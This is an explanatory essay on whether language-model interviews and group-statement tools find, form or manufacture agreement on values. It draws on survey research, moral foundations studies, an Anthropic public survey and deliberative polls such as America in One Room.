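# Do language models find agreement on values or produce it by how they ask?

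## What is the difference between finding agreement and manufacturing it?

Researchers and AI companies now use language models to interview people about their values and to write statements that whole groups can endorse. In one exercise, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer hard questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the interviews, reports in *OpenAI x DFT* that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values that should guide the answer while still disagreeing about abortion itself.

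This result has several possible explanations. The two sides may have shared these values all along, but nobody had asked in the right way. The interview may have made people think and reach new views. Or almost anyone may approve a statement if it is worded gently enough, and a different exercise with the same people might have revived the disagreement.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. A prompt is the text someone gives the model to work from, including any instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes how the model tends to respond. A reward model is a model that developers have adapted to score texts, usually by predicting how much people would like them. The Habermas Machine, a DeepMind system that drafts group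 statements, uses such predictions to choose between drafts.

### Values, preferences and positions

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), the academic paper on the abortion interviews, takes its definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that a person uses in choosing and treats as worth upholding, not merely as instrumental. In the paper's example, someone picking a restaurant for an evening with a dear friend wants a place that is open and allows for some intimacy. Being open is only a practical requirement, but intimacy is a value because it matters to what the person cherishes in the friendship.

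A preference is narrower than a value, since it ranks particular options, and a policy position is a stance on what a law or rule should be. One woman's views on abortion can include all three, and none of them determines the other two. She may think the law should permit abortion (a position), she may want to continue her own pregnancy rather than end it (a preference), and she may care that nobody facing the decision is pressured (a value).

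The interviews produced values of this kind from both the left and the right. From the left, Klingefjord and colleagues list encouraging the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and from the right, helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A chatbot can do both in a single reply, but a legislature cannot both permit and forbid the same abortion. This is a large part of why people agree more easily on values than on policy, and also why agreement on values settles less. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, and that in those cases its chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. The recorded value may then have little to do with why the person holds the position.

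### What people mean by consensus

Reports of consensus conflate several different results. The most common is endorsement, meaning that participants approve a text they are shown. They can do so without changing their own views or even understanding the text in the same way. Klingefjord and colleagues raise this worry about an earlier exercise in which members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot. One resulting principle was that the AI should always do the right thing, which two people with opposite ideas of the right thing can both vote for.

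Convergence is a stronger result than endorsement of a shared text. It means that participants' own views are closer together after the exercise than before, so a researcher has to measure those views both times. A group can endorse a text without converging. If its members began far apart, their views can also move closer without the group reaching a text that everyone would sign.

Opponents may also come to agree on what their dispute is about. They accept the same description of the problem and the same relevant considerations, but weigh those considerations differently. This kind of agreement would not change a vote count, but it may matter a lot to people who have to live with one another.

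Published work does not always distinguish between these. Klingefjord and colleagues write of "value convergence" across the political spectrum, but the phrase refers to participants' judgements of the same values, not to a measured change in their views on abortion. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also reports agreement with a text. Over 1,000 people worldwide were found to "largely agree" with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

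### Do people have views to find?

Sixty years of research give reason to doubt that most people have a view on most questions before anyone asks them. That makes it hard to define genuine agreement as agreement that matches what people really think, because the definition assumes they already had a view.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Converse examined the answers Americans gave when interviewers asked them the same policy questions repeatedly over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Gradual changes of opinion could not explain this, because an answer from two years earlier would then have predicted the latest answer better than one from four years earlier, and in general it did not. On one question,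 about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, the data fitted almost perfectly a model with two groups: people with a fixed opinion, who made up less than a fifth of the electorate, and people who answered at random. Converse called the random answers "non-attitudes". He did not think bad questions were to blame, because people who had brought up a subject themselves gave much steadier answers about it.

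Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found much the same instability. On two questions, each asked twice, six months apart, between 45% and 55% of people gave the same answer both times, compared with roughly 30% expected by chance. But they thought Converse's verdict was too extreme. They argued that most people hold many conflicting "considerations", or reasons for leaning one way or the other. When asked a question, people think of only a few of these, especially any that the questionnaire or recent events have just made prominent, and answer from that sample.

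The best-known example of earlier questions changing people's answers is a Cold War experiment. When interviewers asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, 37% said yes. In another group, who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, 73% said yes to the communist reporters. Answers about abortion also shift depending on, for example, whether the preceding questions concern religion or women's rights. These effects are not limited to people who know little about politics.

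Psychologists found something similar in choices between options. In 1995 Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, looked back on experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein had begun in the 1960s, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets:

- The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

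Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose the two about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one. Gamblers seem to focus on the odds when they choose and on the sums of money when they set a price. Economists had assumed that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking, a principle called procedure invariance, but here the rankings differed.

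Another of Slovic's examples is closer to a question of values. Researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose that one. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would favour the programme that saved more lives, so the way researchers asked the question reversed the majority preference.

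These findings have limits. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though an interview about values offers none of these. Values may also be steadier than the preferences that people build on them. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) hold that people work out specific preferences from more basic values, although they describe those values as "labile", or easily changed. Zaller later acknowledged that his 1992 book on public opinion had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape and that people may be unable to put into words when a survey prompts them. This gives some support to interviewing, because a patient interviewer might uncover attitudes that a questionnaire misses.

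Most people have thought about abortion, but far fewer have thought about which values a chatbot should follow when someone asks it for advice about abortion. Many probably form their answer while they are being asked. If so, no elicitation design is neutral. An elicitation design here means every choice about how to collect and combine views, which covers the questions, the interviewer, the participants, the model and the rule that selects the output. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) draw the same conclusion for groups in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They argue that a collective will does not exist independently of some procedure for expressing it, and that polls, voting platforms and language-model summaries all build in assumptions about what makes a result representative.

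Slovic quotes a comparison that he and two colleagues had made: the designers of surveys that put a price on the environment work as architects, not as archaeologists. Some designs are still better than others. Revel and Pénigaud think a representation of the public can be fallible without being arbitrary, provided it responds to real changes in what people want.

### Found, formed and manufactured agreement

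It is more useful to ask whether the agreement would have appeared under another reasonable design, and whether it would last, than to ask whether it is "genuine," a word that presupposes too much. A design is reasonable here if people on both sides of the dispute would accept it as fair before seeing its results.

Agreement is found if it existed before the exercise, whether or not anyone had noticed it, and would turn up under other reasonable designs. It is formed if people reach it during the exercise by weighing reasons and keep it afterwards. It is manufactured if it appears because of the design and disappears under an equally reasonable one.

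| | Before the exercise | Under another reasonable design | Some time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Present, perhaps unnoticed | Appears | Remains |
| Formed | Absent | Appears, if people again get the chance to weigh reasons | Remains |
| Manufactured | Absent | Disappears | May fade or remain |

The bottom right cell needs explaining because durability does not prove that agreement was found. One-sided persuasion can also have lasting effects. If a second exercise that looked just as fair would have moved the same people equally firmly to a different shared view, then the design produced the agreement, however long it lasts.

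The percentages from the Cold War experiment don't show on their own whether the majority was manufactured or closer to formed agreement. The 73% majority vanished when the question about American reporters did not come first, which suggests it was manufactured. But the earlier question also reminded people of a good reason, that a country which wants access for its own reporters should grant the same to others. If people in the 37% group would also have changed their answer on hearing that reason, and kept the new answer after hearing the arguments against it, the majority was closer to formed agreement.

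The way a question is asked can also produce disagreement. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of the World Values Survey, which asks people whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The survey does not ask what faith or science protects in their lives, and the Institute suspects that those answers would overlap far more. It may be right. We have no more reason to assume that a questionnaire is neutral when it shows disagreement than that an interview is neutral when it shows agreement, so each result needs checking against the other.

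### Where false agreement could come from

OpenAI writes of CoVal, its dataset of public judgements on model behaviour, that "different prompts, populations, and aggregation choices" lead to different results. Those are three of the five things to check when a language-model exercise reports broad agreement.

Framing is the wording, order and context of a question or statement. The reporters experiment is an example. A chatbot interview has many more opportunities for framing than a printed questionnaire, because the chatbot chooses each question based on the last answer.

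A statement's abstraction level is how general it is, from a broad principle to a ruling on one case. The Institute says openly that people agree much more when the question is "slightly more abstract", and it regards this as a merit of its method. It is a merit only if people still agree when they return to particular cases.

The abortion interviews used a sample that matched the United States on age, sex and political affiliation, which is better than taking whoever volunteers. Klingefjord and colleagues still caution that the results may not carry over to countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

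Model tendencies are the opinions, phrasings and omissions that come from a language model's training rather than from what participants say. They matter most when the model writes the text that people judge. In the abortion study, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to model bias, and that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people.

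The last source is the rule that selects an exercise's output, which is easy to miss because it applies after participants have finished. Every exercise needs such a rule, and it can make a divided group look united. Many systems use bridging, which selects statements with support across groups that usually disagree. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve another. A bridging rule picks the second. If the parties are equal in size, the first statement has 45% support overall and the second has 32.5%, so more than two-thirds of the group have not approved the statement presented as common ground. A rule can also make a group look more united by excluding disagreements. The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped any comparison between two values on which a substantial minority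 disagreed with the rest, but by its count this removed only 2 of 71 comparisons, so the rule can't have created much of the agreement the Institute reported.

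## How much do people agree on values when no language model is involved?

Ordinary questionnaires show a lot of agreement on values between countries, and some between political opponents. Anyone who reports shared values from a language-model exercise needs to compare them with this baseline, because much of the agreement may have been visible without the model.

### Nations rank values in much the same order

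The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the survey behind one of the largest comparisons of people's values. Respondents see 56 or 57 values, such as honesty, equality and wealth, each with a short explanation, and rate how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. The scale runs from −1, for values opposed to the person's principles, through 0, for unimportant ones, to 7, for values "of supreme importance". It has only one negative step because people rarely reject a value outright. Researchers average the ratings into ten broader types. Benevolence, for example, includes honesty, loyalty and helpfulness towards people one is close to, while universalism includes values that extend to outsiders, such as social justice and equality.

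*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. On average, people rated benevolence highest, followed by universalism and self-direction (thinking and acting independently), which tied. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism came next, and stimulation, tradition and power came last. To measure how closely each nation shared this order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated its ten scores with the average scores of the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.92, and the lowest was 0.80, for Chile. Samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54 gave nearly the same result.

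The main exception was Africa, where Black African teachers and students rated conformity above everything else and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. The value priorities of students in six African nations correlated on average 0.73 with the worldwide pattern but 0.94 with one another, so these students seem to share a different order. Schwartz and Bardi concede that rating abstract values on a numerical scale, without any context, does not suit part of the world's population. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not separate all ten types of values.

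People might rate values as important only because the words sound admirable. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the ratings correlate with behaviour, including voting and choice of occupation. In Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves in a good light did not rate values as more important than other people did.

A more serious limit is that the correlations compare national averages. If half a country put tradition first and half put it last, its average would look like that of a country where everyone considered it moderately important. Groups can also differ even when their averages are highly correlated. The averages of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, for instance, and students more about pleasure and self-direction.

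Anthropologists' records also suggest that people agree widely on values, and these records don't rely on rating scales. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. They went through ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, from over 600 sources, and found that people approved of these behaviours almost without exception. Curry concludes in Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* that everyone everywhere shares "a common moral code".

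People share the code in the sense that they approve of each item on the list, but two of those items, helping relatives and helping the group, can conflict. Suppose an official has one job to give away and must choose between a needy cousin and a stranger who would serve the town better. Approving of both items does not settle who should get the job.

### The same ranking can lead to opposite choices

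Suppose that two groups both rank kindness above honesty, and honesty above obedience. They differ only in how much weight they give to honesty:

| | Kindness | Honesty | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Group B | 6 | 3 | 1 |

A hospital proposes that doctors tell every dying patient the full prognosis, whether or not the patient asks. Both groups accept that this would increase honesty by three units and reduce kindness by two. Group A gives honesty a weight of 5 and kindness a weight of 6, so it values the gain at 3 × 5 = 15 and the loss at 2 × 6 = 12, and supports the proposal. Group B gives kindness the same weight but honesty a weight of 3, so it values the gain at 3 × 3 = 9 and the loss at 12, and opposes the proposal. The two groups' weights have a correlation of 0.90, close to the average that Schwartz and Bardi found between nations.

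Nobody has weights this exact, but the arithmetic shows how people can agree on a ranking and still disagree bitterly about a decision. A ranking gives only the order of the values, and a trade-off depends on how much more one value matters than another. Even people with identical weights might choose differently. If some members of Group A thought the policy would reduce kindness by three units, they would put the loss at 18 and vote against it, while weighing the values the same way as the rest of the group.

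Value researchers expect this kind of conflict, and Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* makes conflicts between its ten types of value part of the theory. American liberals and conservatives are a real example of people who share a ranking but differ on how far apart its items are. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, both sides think marginalised groups and the environment are most at risk of harm, but liberals see a huge gap in vulnerability between the marginalised and the powerful, while conservatives see a smaller one. Two people could therefore both want to prevent harm, and agree about who is most exposed to it, but still disagree about a policy that protects one group at the expense of another.

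### Liberals and conservatives share some moral concerns more than others

Within the United States, left and right may not even share a ranking. The main evidence comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists first developed to explain moral differences between cultures. They hold that people are born ready to learn several kinds of moral concern, which each culture then develops in its own way. The original five are:

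- care, which means protecting others from harm, especially the vulnerable
- fairness, which covers justice, rights and returning what one receives
- loyalty to one's group, along with hostility to traitors
- authority, meaning respect for legitimate leaders and traditions
- purity, which means avoiding physical and spiritual contamination, and includes chastity and self-control.

The researchers measure these concerns with two kinds of question. On relevance items, people say how much a consideration, such as whether someone was denied their rights, matters when they decide what is right or wrong. On judgment items, they say how much they agree with a statement, for example that chastity is still an important virtue for teenagers.

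Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, first asked 1,613 adult volunteers on a research website how relevant various concerns were to their moral judgments. Liberals rated care and fairness as more relevant than conservatives did, and loyalty, authority and purity as less relevant. Liberals also rated care and fairness far above the other three, while strong conservatives rated all five more equally. But people across the political spectrum agreed that care and fairness were very relevant.

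Another of their studies asked more visceral questions. Visitors to a second website said how much money they would need to do unpleasant things in secret, such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. The options ranged from nothing to a million dollars, plus a refusal to do it for any amount. The 6,619 people who placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative demanded the most money, on average, for violating fairness, and that average was close to a million dollars at every point on the scale. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives demanded slightly more than liberals to violate care or fairness, the opposite of the prediction. The political gaps were larger for loyalty and authority.

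If both sides endorse a group statement written by a language model that appeals to compassion and fairness, they probably shared those concerns already. That would still count as finding agreement, but the exercise would deserve little credit for it. Support from both sides for a statement about loyalty, authority or purity would be more impressive.

People who agree that fairness matters may also mean different things by it. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split fairness into two foundations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies psychologists study most.) Equality means equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality means that people are rewarded in line with what they contribute. In samples totalling 3,902 people from 19 nations, the average correlation between the two was only 0.21.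 People on the left cared more about equality and people on the right more about proportionality, so both could support a "fair" tax system but want different taxes.

In all 19 nations, the average person scored higher on proportionality than on equality, which looks like another shared ranking. The wording may explain part of the difference. Several equality items propose that everyone should have about the same income, while one proportionality item says only that a worker's effort should affect the size of a raise. Milder equality items might have produced a smaller difference, or none.

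### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing everywhere?

Scores can be meaningfully compared between countries only if people with the same level of concern answer in the same way. This property is called measurement invariance, and the original questionnaire had problems with it. Atari and colleagues cite a study of a short version in 27 countries, which concluded that its scores could not be meaningfully compared. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reported a more favourable result from 30 societies, where the five foundations appeared as separate factors. Atari and colleagues object that this analysis sorted societies into just two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD.

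The revised questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations, and people rate how well each statement describes them. It omits the earlier relevance items, which had made the scores less consistent and confused some researchers. Five of the six foundations passed the test of comparability across the 19 nations, although loyalty only just did. Purity failed because about 40% of the baseline levels of its items differed between countries, above the accepted limit of 25%. The item that performed worst compared the human body to a temple.

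The contrast between liberal and conservative moralities may also be partly American. In American data, care and equality form one cluster and the other four moral foundations form another. Atari and colleagues found that all six form a single cluster in 16 of the 19 nations.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), however, argues that measurement invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparing cultures. Even so, the temple item is a reason for caution when putting one statement to people around the world and counting their approvals. If the same answer can reflect different levels of concern in a questionnaire that psychologists spent years refining, it can also do so in a vote on a newly written principle.

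The type of question can also change how divided one country looks. In a second study by Graham and colleagues, with 2,212 Americans, political identity was only weakly related to how relevant people called loyalty (0.11, where 0 means no relation), but strongly related to their agreement with judgment items about loyalty (0.67). One item was that the government should improve the well-being of its own people even if this sometimes comes at the expense of other nations. Agreeing with it means accepting a trade-off, which rating relevance does not require. The difference needs some caution, because answers to the four loyalty judgment items were only weakly correlated and so made a poor scale.

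In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) argue that the questionnaire exaggerates moral disagreement. They point out that, according to the theory itself, people reach moral verdicts quickly and without knowing why, so asking them to describe their own principles may mostly reveal how they like to talk about morality. The researchers instead showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of acts, drawn from 74 short descriptions of wrongdoing, and asked which was worse. One pair was a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work and a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

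People on the left and right ranked the acts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. The correlation between Americans who voted for Trump in 2020 and those who voted for Biden was 0.95. When another sample of 2,321 Americans compared items from the questionnaire in the same way, the correlation between left and right was below 0.4, though with a wide margin of error.

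So people agreed more about cases than about principles, even though the usual worry about value exercises is that agreement falls as principles become more specific. The choice of cases probably explains much of this. The descriptions deliberately avoided political content, so they left out the cases that parties fight over. The acts also varied widely in seriousness, and almost any two groups will rank acts similarly if the list includes both terrible and trivial ones. Blumenau and Lauderdale show that American political opponents share many everyday moral reactions, but we shouldn't expect the same result for abortion or gun control.

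### Opponents think they disagree more than they do

Partisans tend to overestimate these differences. Many of the 2,212 Americans in the second study by Graham and colleagues (1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives) answered the questionnaire again as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) compared these guesses with real liberals' and conservatives' answers. Participants were right about which side cared more about each foundation, but they exaggerated the differences in their guesses about their own side as well as their opponents.

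The word "typical" may have contributed, since it can bring to mind a committed activist more readily than an average voter. The volunteers were also not a representative sample. But if the result holds more widely, people who join any well-run exchange of views will probably find that they agree more than they expected. This may surprise and even move them, though nobody has changed their mind. A participant's surprise is therefore weak evidence that an AI system helped form the agreement, because a table of accurate survey results might have been just as surprising.

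### What Americans agree on about AI

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models and so has a stake in the answers, commissioned the largest recent survey on the subject. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic published the first results of the series, called the Anthropic Public Record, in June 2026. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, and the national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points.

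Among respondents, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 69% of independents. Anthropic describes "broad consensus across topics" and says people differed mainly in how strongly they felt. Some results were unfavorable to AI companies, including Anthropic. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed.

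An eleven-point gap between the parties is small by American standards, and there were majorities in every state, so this is good evidence of shared support for some government role. But "involved" is a broad term, and the 71% can include both people who want the government to license every powerful model and people who want it to do very little. Of the eight specific areas in the survey, only privacy (56%) and child safety (52%) had a majority in favour of more than a minimal role. Legal liability for harm had 49%.

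The lists of answers also shaped the result. Respondents chose their top three hopes from 17 that Anthropic had written, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer, which hardly anyone opposes. For fears, they went through 20 possible harms, and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". That count was 64% for job loss, but a majority said they were not worried about 17 of the 20 harms. Anthropic warns that the figures for hopes and fears are not comparable because it asked about them in different ways. But job loss and dependence on AI for thinking were also among the top fears when Anthropic's chatbot interviewed 81,000 Claude users, so the lists probably did not create those two fears, although Claude users are very different from the general public.

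Similar answers from two parties also do not amount to agreement among their members. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for AI companies in their top three and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Anthropic writes that Americans "converged on two answers", but neither was chosen by a majority. If 47% of each party had chosen liability, there would have been no partisan gap on that answer, and many members of the same party would still have disagreed about what mattered most.

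The published results also do not show what people would give up. Many Americans hope AI will cure diseases, and many want companies to put safety before growth. These aims could conflict if extra safety testing delayed a cancer treatment, but Anthropic reports no question about how long a delay people would accept.

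## What does deliberation do to opinions when people run it themselves?

Ordinary surveys record what people think when they have had little reason to prepare. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the same people would think if they had good information and time to discuss it with others who disagree. Most deliberative polls involve no language model, so they indicate how much agreement discussion can produce without one.

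### How a deliberative poll works

The basic steps, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?* also describes, are as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the population and survey its members before showing them any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which advisers with opposing views have checked for balance.
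3. They meet, usually for a weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups. The organisers assign people to groups at random, and a trained moderator leads each one.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
5. Participants privately complete the original questionnaire again.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without attending, so that researchers can tell the effect of the event from changes in the country at large.

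Fishkin and Luskin explain that some polls give participants another questionnaire when they arrive, which helps separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of anything they read or heard beforehand.

Participants in a deliberative poll never vote by a show of hands, and nobody asks them for a joint statement, whereas citizens' juries try to agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll can show that opinions converged, but it produces no text for anyone to endorse, and participants who still disagree at the end can say so without annoying the rest of the group.

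### America in One Room

The best-known recent example took place over a weekend in a Dallas hotel in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 523 registered voters who completed the weekend and a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion took opposite sides and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer on its side.

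The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26, while the control group hardly changed. Some of the shifts were very large. Support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. These are the average ratings on five of the proposals, before and after:

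| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

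On all five, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one moved further. It looks as if both sides heard an argument that was new mainly to one of them, rather than meeting in the middle as people usually picture compromise. Democrats, for example, worried about the cost of some proposals and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different economies.

Across all 26 proposals, the published averages imply that a weekend of well-organised discussion narrowed the typical gap between the parties from about 3.9 points to 3.0, or by roughly a quarter. On the Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarised.

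The people with the most extreme views also moved inward on all 26 proposals. Some inward movement is expected even without deliberation, because survey answers are unstable and someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only move inward. But members of the control group had the same room to move, and the difference between the two groups was still significant on every proposal.

Participants also felt warmer towards their opponents. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35.

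### Most of the change faded

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants moved from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then back up to 4.01 by July. On foreign policy, they moved from 3.87 to 2.87, then back up to 3.71. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seem to disappear, and the warmer feelings towards the other party had largely reverted too.

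Other effects did last. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing. Shortly before the election they favoured Biden over Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. We should be careful with that figure, because the participants were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the control group at the start. In the researchers' own model, the weekend's opinion changes account for only about two percentage points of extra support for Biden.

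Fishkin and colleagues do not think the reversion defeats the purpose of deliberative polling. They argue that a government consulting the public wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that participants then go home to their usual friends and news sources, in this case during a bitter election campaign. This is a reasonable defence of deliberative polling as a way of giving advice, but formed agreement has to last, and on this evidence much of the convergence in Dallas did not. That doesn't show that the design manufactured the convergence, since nobody ran a second, equally fair weekend with different organisers to see whether the same opinions would emerge.

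*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for AI-assisted deliberation, cites the follow-up as evidence that deliberation reduces hostility between parties "with persistent effects". The follow-up found nearly the opposite about hostility.

### Deliberative polls about AI

Researchers have since used the method to ask the public about AI itself. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups. A month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* explains that Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other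 companies helped organise that event.

Two earlier forums on chatbots and agents involved 1,500 people from six countries. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports, as a recurring theme, that people are open to various uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. This agreement is fairly weak, since one person might consider a line in the terms of service enough information while another would want a warning on every answer.

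The choice of topic can also limit the result. The guiding questions of the 2025 forum were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. A participant who does not want companies to deploy agents at all has to challenge the questions before answering them.

### Agreement on what the dispute is about

Deliberation may do more to clarify a disagreement than to end it. Suppose a town has to choose between coal, natural gas and wind power, and its residents fall into three equal groups:

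- The first group prefers coal to gas, and gas to wind.
- The second prefers gas to wind, and wind to coal.
- The third prefers wind to coal, and coal to gas.

If the town votes on two options at a time, coal beats gas, gas beats wind, and wind beats coal, each by two to one. No option beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

Now suppose everyone comes to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and pollution. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. The residents who put wind first because it is clean have a reason to rank gas above coal. Every resident then has a favourite somewhere on the line from coal to wind and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Gas then beats both coal and wind by two to one, even though each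 group's first choice is unchanged.

List, Luskin and colleagues looked for this change in nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues (*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, 2013). For each issue, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. On seven issues that had received little public attention, the average share rose from 49% before deliberation to about 63% after. On three prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, the average started at 75% and barely changed.

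After deliberating, people were more likely to see the choice in the same terms, but agreement on the best option did not generally increase. List and colleagues measured, in effect, the chance that two participants picked at random have the same first choice. This chance rose on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell by about five percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that learning contributed to the increase in shared structure. The participants who knew most at the end showed a larger average increase (15 percentage points) than those who knew least (5 points). List and colleagues take this as a sign that people were not merely copying the rankings of politicians they liked. In a New Haven experiment, half the participants discussed the local airport before tax-sharing and half did the reverse. The results suggested that most of the increase came from the discussions at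 the event.

But nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas, which is a very different kind of issue from abortion. The shared line could also have come from the briefing. If the organisers describe energy policy as a trade-off between cost and the environment, participants who study the material carefully will probably see it that way. A briefing about jobs and local control might have given them a different line. Researchers could test this by randomly splitting a sample in two and giving each half an equally balanced briefing built around a different trade-off.

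### Like-minded groups move apart

Discussion can also increase polarisation. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people in Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

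Psychologists call this group polarization, and Sunstein has proposed two causes. If most members of a group favour civil unions, most of the arguments they hear will be in favour too, so each person hears new reasons for the opinion they already held. People also compare themselves with other members and may shift their views to fit in.

Deliberative polls counter both causes. Random assignment mixes the parties within each group, the briefing and the experts cover both sides, and the moderator raises arguments nobody has mentioned. Since the final answers are private and there is no vote, people have less reason to go along with the majority. Fishkin and colleagues expect partisans to change most on polarised issues because they have rarely taken the other side's arguments seriously before.

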